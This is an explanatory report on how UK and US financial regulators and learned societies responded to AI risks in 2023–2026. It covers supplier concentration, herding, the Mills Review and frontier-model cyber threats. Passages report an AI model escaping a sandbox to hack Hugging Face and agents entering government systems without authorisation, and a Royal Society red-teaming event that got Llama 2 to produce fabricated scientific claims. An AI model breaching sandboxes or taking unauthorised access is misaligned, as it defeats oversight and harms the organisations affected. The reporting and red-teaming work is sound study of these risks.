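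In 2023 the PRA published principles for managing model risk. Under these principles, banks should keep a list of their models, grade them by importance, have people outside the development team check them, and monitor them in use. Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, wrote in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that the principles apply to any technology but deliberately include points about AI. General-purpose models may still be hard to manage this way. In *The Mills Review*, a study for the FCA's board, Mills (2026) warned that checks at a single point in time do not always catch problems such as drift, in which a model becomes less reliable as conditions change.

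### Ten banks and one supplier

Other harms arise only when firms have something in common. Suppose ten banks each depend on an AI system to screen payments for fraud. Each system is down on 1% of days, and the bank's payments stop on those days. The banks could use ten suppliers whose failures are independent, or they could all use the same supplier.

| Result | Ten independent suppliers | One shared supplier |
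|---|---|---|
| Days of service lost in a year, added up across the banks | 36.5 | 36.5 |
| Days a year with at least one bank down | About 35 | 3.65 |
| Days with five or more banks down | One in about 113,000 years | 3.65 a year |

Suppose ten banks each depend on a supplier that is down on 1% of days. If the suppliers are independent, the chance that at least one bank is down on a given day is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, and the chance that five or more are down is about 1 in 41 million. If all ten banks share one supplier, both chances are 1%.

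Customers lose the same amount of service whether ten banks go down one at a time or all at once, so a conduct regulator that only added up the disruption would see no difference. A stability regulator would see a large one, because people can often pay from an account elsewhere when one bank is down, but wages do not arrive and shops cannot take payments when all ten are down.

Sharing a supplier may still be worth the risk if that supplier is more reliable. If it were ten times as reliable, the banks would lose a combined 3.65 days of service a year, but they would still all lose service at the same time about once every 2.7 years.

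The same arithmetic applies when firms act alike. Regulators call this herding, and it can happen without any firm's system breaking down. Suppose ten funds each hold £100 million of the same bond, and each fund's model gives a false signal to sell on 1% of days. The market can probably absorb one fund's sale. If the funds share a model, all ten sell on the same day, for a total of £1 billion. The price drops, and the drop may prompt other firms to sell. Funds with different suppliers can also herd if their models learned from similar data.

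Shared models can hurt customers directly too. If three lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of good applicants, and their mistakes are independent, only one good applicant in 1,000 gets three refusals. If the lenders use the same model, one in ten does. A regulator that inspected each lender separately would find the same error rate in both cases. Mills warned that similar models could also lead firms to withdraw together from particular groups of customers.

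Real firms fall somewhere between full independence and full sharing. The evidence of AI herding comes largely from simulations. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese article based on a Financial Times report, describes a Wharton School simulation of AI trading programs. The programs did not communicate, but they could end up manipulating prices by repeatedly reacting to each other's trades. According to the article, JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater still do not let AI decide trades by itself. The Bank is working with foreign authorities on its own simulations to learn when AI traders would herd and what might prevent it.

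### The 2026 survey of firms

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) draws on answers the Bank and the FCA collected from 196 firms, including banks, insurers and investment firms. Of these, 105 completed the full survey, which included detailed questions about AI agents (systems that can take actions as well as answer questions). DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reported the main figures. The table compares them with those from the previous survey, including a figure for cloud providers from Lewis Silkin (2024).

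| Measure | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | 75% | 86% |
| Share of AI systems from outside suppliers | 33% | 39% |
| The same share among systems that firms consider highly material | 35% | 53% |
| Share of cloud and computing relationships held by the three largest providers | 73% | 79% |

The regulators cautioned that the two surveys differed in scope and in who responded, so some of the change may not be real. Still, the biggest increase was in outside suppliers' share of the most important systems. In 2024 the three largest suppliers of AI models made up only 44% of the model providers firms reported, so firms appeared to share cloud services more than they shared models.

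Agents were common but had little freedom. In the full survey, 80% of firms had deployed them, and another 14% planned to within a year. Agents could act within preset rules at 46% of firms, but only 2%, or about two firms, let them start and complete actions with little real-time human involvement. No more than 9% expected to use agents within a year for a sensitive task such as executing trades, initiating payments or approving outcomes for customers. Dependence on suppliers therefore seems to be a problem already, before herding among autonomous agents has become much of one.

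Only 24% of surveyed firms said they understood their outside suppliers' systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances about safety, according to 凤凰网. Although 94% had a firm-wide AI policy or set of standards, only around half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems. The figures are self-reported, and the survey did not measure how many customers AI had harmed.

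The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published the same month, collects examples of good practice and areas for improvement. The FCA drew the examples from its supervision, its contact with industry and its AI Lab, which helps firms test AI systems. Such examples show firms how supervisors interpret existing rules, but they do not create new rules.

### "Wait and see"

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury of taking a "wait and see" approach that risked serious harm to consumers and the financial system. It called on the Bank and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests, and on the FCA to explain by the end of 2026 how consumer protection rules apply to AI. It also wanted the Treasury to bring the major AI and cloud providers under regulators' oversight by the same date.

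Breeden rejected the accusation in April. She pointed to the principles on model risk, regular surveys, roundtables with firms, and a consortium in which regulators and industry study risks such as concentration among suppliers. The FPC was also monitoring four areas: AI in banks' and insurers' main decisions, AI in financial markets, dependence on AI suppliers, and cyber threats. The cyber threats became more urgent during 2026 as frontier models got better at hacking. The FPC had found no evidence that firms were using advanced AI in ways that threatened the financial system, but it expected the risks to grow, perhaps quickly. It asked for more work on agents in payments and markets.

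The Bank partly accepted the recommendation on stress tests, which examine whether banks could survive bad events. It was analysing AI scenarios to inform its broader stress testing and adding AI to its cyber and operational tests. It did not promise a separate AI stress test.

The Bank's scenarios also cover investment in AI. The FPC warned that a sharp fall in the prices of AI-related assets could threaten financial stability, especially if companies borrow more to build data centres. This risk does not depend on AI systems giving wrong answers or breaking down.

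Breeden's examples show that the Bank was active, but most are research, guidance or monitoring, and the Committee wanted regulators and ministers to make more use of their powers. In the October survey, very few firms had given agents broad autonomy, which fits the Bank's view that the most advanced uses were not yet a systemic threat. But outside suppliers provided a growing share of important systems, which supports the Committee's case for acting sooner on supplier dependence.

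### Critical third parties

The UK already has a legal tool for shared dependence, the critical third parties regime. Parliament created it in 2023, and the regulators' rules took effect in January 2025. The Treasury can designate a supplier if a failure or disruption of its services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Bank, the PRA and the FCA then oversee the supplier's services to financial firms. The supplier must meet resilience standards, run tests and report serious incidents, while the firms remain responsible for their own backup plans.

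The regime applies to any technology, so the Treasury could designate an AI developer. When Breeden wrote to the Committee on 1 April 2026, the Treasury had not designated any company, although officials were gathering evidence for decisions.

Designating the biggest cloud companies would cover much of the dependence in the survey, including AI models that run on their servers. But the regime is designed for disruption, so it suits the ten banks that lose their fraud screening better than the ten funds that sell together, because the funds' models are running normally.

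Delay could also make the dependence harder to undo. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that some participants expected changing AI providers to become harder as firms build models into agents throughout their main business processes. Several suggested that the Bank could bring financial and technology companies together to agree minimum standards for AI suppliers.

### The Mills Review

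The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, an executive director, to study how AI could change retail financial services by 2030 and beyond. He started work in late 2025, before the Committee reported, although Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes ‘landmark’ AI review* (2026) presents his report as following MPs' criticism of regulators. The report came out on 6 July 2026 and drew on 140 written submissions and an online survey of 5,026 people with bank accounts.

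About 26% of consumers trusted general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, and many did not realise that they might have little or no formal recourse if the advice went wrong. Among the 92% who did at least one personal finance activity, such as budgeting or saving, 16% used AI to help, mostly to summarise, explain or compare information. One in five people who used AI for their finances had uploaded personal data or documents, such as bank statements.

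The survey did not test the quality of the AI's advice. Consumer advisers told the review about several cases in which people had made poor financial decisions because AI gave them inaccurate or incomplete information. But Mills thought AI could help many people who now get no advice. Only 9% of consumers use traditional financial advice, and £300 billion sits in low-interest accounts.

The review describes five roles a person can have as AI takes on more of the work. Some rules come under strain much earlier than others.

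| Person's role | Example | Where strain appears |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | AI explains an account's features | Many firms depend on a few providers |
| Collaborator | AI and the customer compare savings products | AI outside the FCA's perimeter starts to influence choices |
| Consultant | AI builds a plan for switching accounts | Its recommendations resemble regulated advice |
| Approver | AI prepares a transfer for the customer to approve | Firms find it harder to prove consent and proper oversight |
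| Observer | AI acts within agreed limits and keeps a log | Firms struggle to show that anyone has meaningful control |

Mills concluded that the existing framework was sound and that the FCA should adapt it gradually. The biggest change he wanted the FCA to monitor was risk that spreads across firms through shared models, data and infrastructure. He made seven recommendations for the FCA to consider:

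- review how general-purpose models outside the perimeter affect financial decisions;
- coordinate more closely with other authorities, including AISI, and prepare a joint response to AI incidents that affect many firms;
- monitor the move towards autonomous systems and clarify how existing rules apply to them;
- expand the AI Lab so that the FCA can assess models independently;
- lead work on a framework for identifying and authorising AI agents and holding someone accountable for them;
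- build AI tools that help supervisors spot problems across firms, with people still making the decisions;
- explore a free AI service that gives the public reliable financial guidance.

The first recommendation attracted the most attention. In *A senior FCA official says Britain should weigh regulating AI models directly*, Stanciuc (2026) called the difference in recourse between a regulated adviser and a chatbot the crux of Mills's argument. Mills suggested a further review within three to six months, after which the FCA could change its guidance, recommend a new perimeter to the government or make no change. The Treasury defines the perimeter, so the FCA could not on its own bring ChatGPT inside it. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026) states that the FCA will carry out this further review, but Mills only asked the FCA to consider it and left the decision to its board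 and executives.

Firms argue that the current boundary is unfair as well as risky. A bank's chatbot has to comply with the Consumer Duty, while a general chatbot that gives the same answer may not have to. Developers could also start charging for product placement or referrals, and Mills worried that a business much like regulated advice could become established before regulators began overseeing it. But developers might block financial questions if they needed full authorisation to answer them, which is the same risk as with treating every chatbot as a medical device.

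Mills pointed to a more limited option, the Designated Activities Regime, which lets the Treasury bring a specific activity under FCA rules without requiring full authorisation. It could cover personalised product recommendations, for instance, but not a chatbot's explanation of what a pension is. He also asked the FCA to consider seeking stronger powers under the critical third parties regime, which now covers only systemic problems. A chatbot that gave thousands of people bad advice might never threaten financial stability, so the current regime would offer those people little protection.

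### A withdrawn rule in the United States

The US came closer than the UK to a specific rule on how investment firms use predictive technology. In July 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates brokers and investment advisers, proposed that firms check whether the technology they used to predict or guide investors' behaviour put the firm's interests ahead of its customers'. For example, a trading app might learn which alerts make people trade more often, and so earn the broker more money at the customers' expense. The firm would have had to remove such a conflict or neutralise its effect, and telling customers about it would not have been enough.

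Critics said the definition of the technology was so broad that it could cover ordinary spreadsheets. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, together with more than a dozen others. Brokers must still act in retail customers' best interest when they recommend an investment, and investment advisers still owe their clients a fiduciary duty. The proposal would also have covered features that influence investors without recommending anything, such as those alerts. In the UK, the Consumer Duty could apply to such an app if it led to poor outcomes for retail customers.

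American law is more specific about refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must give a rejected applicant the main reasons or explain how to request them, so a low score from an opaque model is not a sufficient explanation. The Act's protection against bias may weaken, because in November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to stop treating a neutral lending practice as a breach merely because it has a discriminatory effect. If that became the rule, an applicant whom a model marked down for their postcode would find it harder to bring a case.

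The SEC's proposal dealt with conflicts of interest and would not have prevented herding, although Gary Gensler, then the agency's chair, warned repeatedly that firms might come to rely on the same few AI models. US bank regulators' power over shared suppliers is older than the UK's. The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets them examine certain services that outside companies perform for banks, without waiting for the Treasury to designate a supplier, as UK regulators must. It does not give them authority over a general chatbot that advises a bank's customers directly.

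## Frontier models as a financial stability risk in 2026

When Breeden wrote to MPs on 1 April 2026, cyber threats were one of four AI-related risks the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) was monitoring. Within two weeks the Bank's governor was treating cyber threats as urgent. Anthropic had announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, which was much better at hacking than earlier models. For that reason, the company had limited access to selected organisations, which were to use the model to secure their software.

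Frontier labs already counted hacking among the severe dangers of AI. On 14 April, Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, said that central banks and regulators had to understand the implications of Anthropic's new model quickly, according to Reuters' *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026). Bailey also chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from 24 countries and jurisdictions. He said it would have been reasonable to think of the conflict in the Gulf as the latest challenge until the news came that Anthropic might have cracked open the whole world of cyber risk.

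That was a first reaction, and the size of the leap is open to argument. Epoch AI (June 2026), in "Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?", reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, but an unclear practical gain in discovering them. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon showed a similar advance. According to the banking trade body UK Finance, tests by AISI found that the latest models could carry out multi-stage attacks with little human input.

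In May the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury issued a joint statement to financial firms. It asked them to strengthen their governance, handling of software flaws, oversight of suppliers and ability to recover, according to Digital Watch's *UK authorities issue guidance on frontier AI cyber risks in finance*. The statement created no new rules, but firms were to act faster under the existing operational resilience rules, with their senior leaders in charge.

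### How a found flaw becomes an outage

In a letter to the House of Commons Treasury Committee on 9 July, Bailey (2026) explained why AI models that are better at hacking matter to the whole financial system. Banks run on complicated software, much of it from the same suppliers. If a model finds a flaw in a component that many banks use, all of them are exposed at once. The supplier has to write a patch, and each bank has to test and install it. Until a bank does so, an attacker who finds the same flaw can exploit it, and AI shortens the time the attacker needs.

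One successful attack on a shared supplier, such as a fraud-screening provider, could stop payments at many banks on the same day. Bailey expected future cyber stress tests to put more weight on failures that disrupt many firms at once.

His less obvious point was that the patches could do damage without any attacker. When firms and suppliers have to make many more changes, with less time to test each one, errors and outages become more likely, and in connected systems they can spread. One precedent, which is not from the Bank's letter, is the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide in July 2024.

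Suppose, for illustration, that a bank installs 200 patches a month and one in 1,000 causes an outage. The bank would have 2.4 outages a year. If AI raised the number of patches tenfold, the bank would have 24. If it also cut its testing to keep up, and the failure rate doubled as a result, it would have 48. The bank could install patches more slowly, but then known flaws would stay open for longer.

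Anthropic said that by 22 May it had used Mythos Preview to identify 23,019 candidate flaws in open-source software, the freely shared code that many commercial products contain. UK Finance reports that the company had disclosed 1,596 of them, about 7%, across 281 projects. These figures are hard to interpret because many candidates may turn out to be harmless or mistaken, and the count comes from the company that built the model. Somebody still has to check them, and open-source projects often have few maintainers.

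### Three scenarios and several limits

In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published two days before Bailey's letter, the FPC judged that progress in frontier AI since December had significantly increased the risks from cyber and operational weaknesses. It used three indicative scenarios to explore how the contest between attackers and defenders might develop. According to Bailey, the outcome depends on how quickly and thoroughly firms improve at finding and fixing flaws, whether the next gains in capability favour attack or defence, and how soon malicious actors gain access to frontier models.

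The level of cyber risk to finance varies across the scenarios, but in all of them firms may have materially more flaws to assess and fix. The patching problem is therefore the firmest part of the analysis, because it does not depend on attackers gaining an advantage. Bailey told firms to plan for a lasting increase in this work rather than a backlog they would eventually clear.

He cautioned that although the models had planned and carried out exploits in test environments, this did not prove that they could reliably break into a well-defended bank. Other evidence suggested that they still struggled to work reliably, persistently and covertly in harder conditions. They could be expensive to run at scale, which would hold back poorer criminals. Access to the most powerful versions was restricted, and people seemed so far to have used them mostly for defence.

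Bailey did not expect these limits to last. Models had already overcome constraints that experts thought serious, and the guardrails that block harmful requests are not always reliable. Expert evidence suggested that open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, would eventually gain the same abilities. Epoch AI later estimated the delay in "Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber" (October 2026). If that gap holds, the restriction on Mythos gave defenders months, which is useful for patching but a short time for a bank to replace an old system.

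Real incidents soon added to the evidence from tests. Investment International reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test meant to be confined to a sandbox, an isolated environment. In September OpenAI admitted that its agents had got into some Australian government systems without authorisation. These cases show that a model can break into a working organisation's systems, but not whether a criminal could direct one against a bank and stay hidden long enough to do serious damage.

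### From patching banks to testing models

Until mid-July, the Bank's public advice was mainly about what financial firms should do. In his Mansion House speech on 14 July, *Growth and regulation* (2026), Bailey called for much stronger coordination of testing before frontier models are widely released. He argued that this testing would have to be international because no country can isolate itself from systems that cross borders. Public authorities would test new models first, and he thought AISI put the UK in a strong position to do this. The models would then be tested across critical national infrastructure, where the UK could draw on its National Cyber Security Centre.

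He did not describe the second stage in detail. Presumably it would let the operators of power grids, telecoms networks and payment systems find weaknesses before attackers had the same tool. It would also give many more people access to a powerful hacking model, so the order of the stages matters.

His other request concerned "bare metal" recovery, which means rebuilding a system from nothing on clean machines when an attacker may have corrupted everything, including the usual means of repair. In the July letter, Bailey had also raised the idea of a stand-in facility that would provide a minimum level of service while a bank rebuilt. Both would help after a faulty software patch as well as an attack, without depending on a lab's cooperation.

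Nine days later, Bailey made the argument to a general audience. A *Daily Mail* article about the Hugging Face incident had called the Bank's defences unsophisticated. In *Letter from the Governor to the Daily Mail* (2026), he rejected this as "totally wrong, unfounded and dangerous", but agreed that the subject was serious. He warned that frontier AI could make attacks easier, outages more disruptive and scams more convincing. By mentioning scams, he linked the stability concern to a kind of harm that a conduct regulator would recognise, in which a customer loses money but the financial system keeps working.

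On 31 August, this time as chair of the FSB, he wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors that frontier AI might change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk enough to undermine confidence across the system. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, he added that many jurisdictions had no protocols for managing how companies develop, release and deploy advanced models. He asked governments to support safe and responsible release as a priority. The Financial Stability Board's *FSB Chair warns of risks arising from frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) models* (2026) said of the board's own plans only that it was looking at what it could do "within its mandate and expertise". The FSB coordinates financial authorities and develops policy with them, but it has no authority over AI companies.

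### Systems that improve themselves

Bailey's article of 30 September went well beyond cyber risk. *Bailey says frontier AI risks are real and increasingly significant* (Ingham, 2026) reports his claim that the most advanced models were improving themselves through "recursive learning". Without an effective way for people to intervene, he argued, this resembles a closed loop in which "the model progressively governs itself". If such a system were powerful enough, society could lose some of its ability to oversee it and step in, a concern that grows with the system's capability.

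The frontier labs would classify this argument as one about loss of control or automated AI research. It does not depend on banks, because a self-improving system that nobody could correct would be a problem even in a country with almost no financial sector.

The closed loop is too strong a description of 2026, since people still choose what labs train and when they release it. METR's estimate for Anthropic also suggests that people and models are working faster together. Bailey's argument is better taken as a warning about what happens if the human role keeps shrinking. In a July footnote, he had made the more modest point that there was emerging evidence of models already accelerating parts of AI research, particularly coding and evaluation.

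Bailey's remedy was "rigorous model testing" before and after deployment, to make sure that intervention is possible and works. A formal regulatory framework might emerge over time, but he did not think it was the right place to start. Lyon (2026), in *Bailey calls for greater AI testing as risks to economy rise*, presents Bailey's article as his most strident call yet for oversight of the industry, although he does not ask for a new law.

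There is a reasonable case for testing models before legislating. A law that required models to pass a test would need a meaningful test, and the labs' difficulties with automated research thresholds show how far off that is. Rules written in 2023 would probably not have covered the cyber problem that worried the Bank in 2026. Testing also produces evidence that a legislature could use.

However, testers first need access to the model. AISI tests largely by voluntary agreement and cannot stop a release. City AM, which published Lyon's report, also said that the White House had told AI companies to hold models back from the UK's safety watchdog. If companies complied, Britain's strength in testing would be of little use for American models. By contrast, Bailey told *Daily Mail* readers that the Bank requires banks to prove their resilience through stress tests and penetration tests, in which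 hired experts try to break in. Banks take those tests because the law gives the Bank power over them. Testing before regulation may be a good way to learn what to regulate, but it gives labs that decline no reason to reconsider.

### Where the mandate runs out

By law, the FPC helps the Bank of England meet its financial stability objective and, subject to that, supports the government's economic policy. The Bank says the committee mainly identifies, monitors and acts on systemic risks to protect the resilience of the UK financial system. Telling banks to patch faster and rebuild better clearly falls within that remit.

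Calling for models to be tested before release is further from the Bank's remit, but the connection to financial stability is direct. An AI company outside the Bank's regulatory perimeter could release a tool that finds flaws in payment software, endangering payments within that perimeter. Bailey asked other bodies to do the testing. He did not claim that the Bank had power over labs, and he could enforce only the legal duties of financial firms and their overseen suppliers.

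Bailey's September argument is the hardest to fit within the Bank of England's mandate. At the Mansion House he had raised two wider problems, how to share scarce electricity among uses of AI and who is liable when an AI agent exceeds its instructions, and said these were "not questions for the Bank of England to answer". In September he took up a larger question, whether society can govern self-improving systems. He argued that central banks must safeguard the system as a whole and "cannot stand aside", and he pointed to payments networks and other institutions whose resilience now depends partly on advances in AI. This explains why a central bank needs the question answered, but it does not make the Bank especially qualified to answer it.

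A governor also exercises no power by writing an article. Governors often comment on matters that other people decide, as Bailey's predecessor, Mark Carney, did in 2015 when he described climate change as a threat to financial stability. Such comments may still use up attention and credibility. A governor who is wrong about recursive learning may find it harder to persuade banks about patching, a subject the Bank knows well.

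### Who got access

Financial authorities relied largely on others for information about Mythos. According to National Technology News' *Global regulators seek Anthropic briefing over AI cyber threats*, Anthropic agreed in May, at Bailey's request, to brief the FSB's members on the flaws the model had found. These members include authorities from the US, China, Japan and Germany. A briefing let them ask questions but not run the model against their own systems. In the UK, the Bank could also use AISI's tests and the National Cyber Security Centre's intelligence.

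Banks had uneven access to frontier models. Bailey wrote in July that many firms were already using the latest models available to them to strengthen their defences. He considered some restriction on the most powerful models an important part of managing the risk. Yet the FPC's report listed differing access as one reason risks had risen. A bank without the most powerful models has to defend itself against flaws that a bank with them can find and fix. Because banks are connected, problems at the weaker bank can spread to the other.

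President Donald Trump temporarily banned foreigners from using Mythos a few weeks before Bailey publicly called for international cooperation in July, according to AInauten's *Global cooperation needed to tackle AI threats, says Bank of England governor*. Bailey warned that the US could not achieve its ambitions alone. Such a ban may keep a dangerous tool from some attackers, but it also keeps it from foreign banks that are connected to American ones and may run the same payment software.

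Financial officials continued to cooperate despite this. The US Treasury and the Bank of England co-chair the G7's cyber group for finance, which planned to accelerate and expand its work on AI. The Bank was also a key contributor to a draft of twelve practices for adopting AI responsibly in finance, which the FSB put out for consultation in June. One covers cyber risk and includes early lessons from frontier models. Across jurisdictions, financial authorities have mostly reinforced their existing rules on cyber risk and resilience rather than writing separate ones for AI. Those rules apply to banks, and none of these measures requires a developer to submit a model for testing.

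The Bank also set up ways for British firms to learn from each other. A group it co-chairs with UK Finance brought firms together with AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre in May and issued guidance in June. The Bank has also published practical advice through an information-sharing forum on building "harnesses", the software that lets a frontier model work on cyber defence in a controlled way (Bank of England's *Frontier AI*).

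### What the episode is evidence of

Bailey dated the Bank's focus on frontier AI and cyber risk to the release of Mythos. The Bank's April list of risks had already included cyber threats, and in September 2025 a post on its staff blog, *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (Denton, 2025), had suggested that payment systems could serve as chokepoints for monitoring and controlling increasingly autonomous AI. But the issue became more urgent for the Bank after Anthropic chose to announce the model. Had the company kept Mythos for internal use and said nothing, the Bank would have had no right under its financial mandate to be told. A sector regulator that depends on such announcements will hear first from the labs that are most open, or most eager to advertise what their models can do.

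The Bank's mandate also determined which danger it worked on. An engineered pandemic would badly hurt the financial system, as COVID-19 did in March 2020, and labs track the biological capabilities that might lead to one. But the Bank's practical programme relies on measures such as software patches and clean machines, which would not help in a pandemic. Cyberattack was the catastrophic risk that the Bank already had tools to address, and it spent months of sustained work on it. Those tools did not apply to the self-improvement argument, which has so far led only to an article.

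Within that limit, the Bank identified a risk that the labs' frameworks leave out. Labs set their cyber thresholds largely by what a model could help an attacker do. Bank supervisors know that changing an institution's software in a hurry can cause problems, so they also saw a danger in defenders using the model exactly as Anthropic intended.

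## What learned societies and professional bodies added

Learned societies can rarely compel anyone, whereas the Bank of England can make banks take its tests. But they can choose their subjects, because no statute defines which harms they should consider. They have used that freedom to review evidence, test models, write codes, join official commissions and make public appeals. They mostly called something unsafe when it caused a harm their members were trained to recognise, though some academies also worked on catastrophic risk.

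### Forty students and one model

On 25 October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit, the Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences, asked 40 postgraduate students of health and climate science to make a language model produce scientific falsehoods. In this kind of test, called red teaming, people attack a system with permission to find its weaknesses. The society ran the event with Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that tests AI. The students used Llama 2, which Meta had released for anyone to download. The Royal Society's invitation, *Science x AI Safety* (2023), placed scientific disinformation among "near-term AI safety risks".

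Each student played two of four roles. A "Good Samaritan" spreads falsehoods in good faith, a "profiteer" wants to make money, an "attention hacker" wants to provoke people, and a "coordinated influence operator" runs a campaign to advance an agenda. Health and climate experts helped write the tasks. One suggested the weedkiller glyphosate as a topic, to see whether the model would pick out only the neutral or positive results.

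The Royal Society's *Red teaming large language models (LLMs) for resilience to scientific disinformation* reports that the students submitted more than 260 answers in two hours, most of which appeared to contain misinformation. Llama 2 generally refused to repeat well-known falsehoods about COVID-19 and climate change, but it did worse on less familiar topics. When a student asked for an advert for an invented oil-based fuel that burns without environmental damage, the model made up statistics and gave sources for them. It also cast doubt on the settled science that humans contribute to rising carbon dioxide, and denied that long Covid exists.

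Bethan Cracknell Daniels, a dengue specialist at Imperial College London, got the model to write a campaign urging all children to have the dengue vaccine, Time reported. Health authorities do not recommend that vaccine for people who have never had dengue. A tester who didn't know this would probably have taken the campaign for an ordinary public health message.

The event is weak evidence about real-world harm because it had no comparison group writing falsehoods without a model, and staff graded the answers quickly with a simplified scheme. Its practical effect is also hard to trace. Meta sent an observer and said it would use the findings to strengthen its safeguards, but it did not have to report what it changed, and anyone who had already downloaded Llama 2 could keep using the old version.

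### What the reviews called a problem

The Royal Society's *Post-graduate science students break Large Language Model guardrails* (2023) promised that the findings would feed into a report on AI in research. That report, *Science in the Age of AI*, came out in May 2024. It dealt mainly with the tools that scientists use, and with how those tools can make research less trustworthy. Other science and engineering bodies chose different problems:

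| Body | Work | What it treated as the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Royal Society | *Science in the Age of AI* (2024) | Results that other scientists cannot reproduce because an AI tool is opaque or proprietary |
| Royal Academy of Engineering | Project on the safety and ethics of autonomous systems (2020) | Machines that meet conditions their designers did not foresee, with nobody clearly responsible |
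| British Academy, with the Royal Society | *Data Management and Use* (2017) | Uses of data that harm people or lose their trust, with no body watching the whole field |
| Royal Statistical Society, with the UK actuaries' institute | *A Guide for Ethical Data Science* (2019) | Biased data, loss of privacy and analysts who work beyond their competence |
| Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) | *Safer Algorithmic Systems* (2023) | Software in use without enough testing, monitoring or independent oversight |

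None of these bodies set a minimum number of deaths in defining AI safety. The ACM's brief is closest to the engineers' view of safety, because it covers the organisation that runs a system as well as the code.

The most visible result came from a 2017 review by the Royal Society and the British Academy, the UK's academy for the humanities and social sciences. The review called for a new body to oversee how organisations use data. That November the government announced the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an advisory body with a similar purpose. The government never gave the centre the legal footing it had promised, and in 2024 turned it into a unit of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In 2018 the Nuffield Foundation, a charity, set up the Ada Lovelace Institute to study data and AI, in collaboration with both academies and the Royal Statistical Society.

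The academies had put human flourishing first among their principles. Harding and Kirk-Giannini exclude flourishing from AI safety, so part of the review's influence was on a question outside even the broad definition.

### Codes of conduct

The ACM, an international society for people who work in computing, revised its code of ethics in 2018. The code tells members to avoid harm and to take "extraordinary care" to identify and reduce risks in machine learning systems. The society can expel a member who breaks the code, but an engineer does not need to be a member to work at a frontier lab.

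In 2018 McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested whether the ACM code changes decisions by giving 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers short scenarios, each with an ethical choice. Telling some of them to consider the code had no observable effect on what they chose. The result is evidence against expecting a code to change behaviour by itself, although the scenarios were hypothetical and a code might still have a slow effect through university courses and company policies.

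The US National Academy of Medicine published a code of conduct for AI in health in May 2025. Its six commitments include ensuring equity, monitoring performance and improving the wellbeing of health workers. "Safe" is one of the ten principles behind them, alongside others such as "effective" and "equitable". A tool that injures nobody could therefore still breach the code, for example if it worked well only for patients at rich hospitals. The code uses "safety" more narrowly than the UK's white paper does, although the code as a whole covers more.

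The academy cannot enforce its code either. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, issued voluntary guidance that overlaps with the code in part, including on monitoring AI tools and reporting safety events confidentially. If the commission made that guidance a condition of accreditation, hospitals would have a strong reason to demand evidence from their suppliers.

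### Radiologists, psychologists and official bodies

The Royal College of Radiologists, which represents doctors who read scans or treat cancer, took part in the UK's health AI commission. The college reports that its president, Stephen Harden, singled out the commission's support for monitoring devices in use, which he said would give doctors the confidence to use AI and protect patients. It is unclear how much of that support is due to the college, since it describes its part only as "involvement" and other contributors also wanted monitoring.

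The Professional Standards Authority, another contributor, could do more to turn a professional norm into an obligation. *PSA welcomes National AI Commission report* (2026) describes how the authority has brought professional regulators together to discuss AI. The authority oversees the ten organisations that by law regulate the UK's health professionals and England's social workers. Those organisations can stop someone from practising. If they required doctors to check every AI-written note, a doctor who signed notes unread could lose the right to work.

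In November 2025 the American Psychological Association publicly warned people not to rely on chatbots or wellness apps as a substitute for a qualified mental health professional. It was concerned that a chatbot that always agrees with a lonely user can increase dependence or reinforce a harmful belief, even without stating anything false. The association asked for randomised trials, stronger protection for children and rules to stop chatbots posing as licensed professionals.

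The psychologists' association had taken the last complaint to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, early in 2025. That September, the agency ordered seven companies to explain how they tested companion chatbots for harm to young people. By then, parents had sued chatbot companies over their children's deaths and the press had covered the cases widely, so the psychologists were one of several sources of pressure.

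### "Severe misalignment"

No regulator has a mandate to protect mathematics, so mathematicians who thought AI was harming it appealed to the public. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in the subject, published a declaration titled *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They signed as individuals, not on behalf of any society. Tao (2026), one of the 25, invited others to sign. More than 7,200 people had signed by 16 September, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026).

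Three days before the declaration, OpenAI had released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Howlett's *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* explains that it is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which are often considered the hardest in mathematics. The medallists objected to companies using such problems as a benchmark, but did not dispute that AI could solve them.

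By "misalignment", the Fields medallists meant that the companies' goals conflicted with those of mathematicians, for whom solving a problem is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen*). In AI safety, the term usually means that a system pursues goals its developers did not intend, but the models in this case did what their developers wanted.

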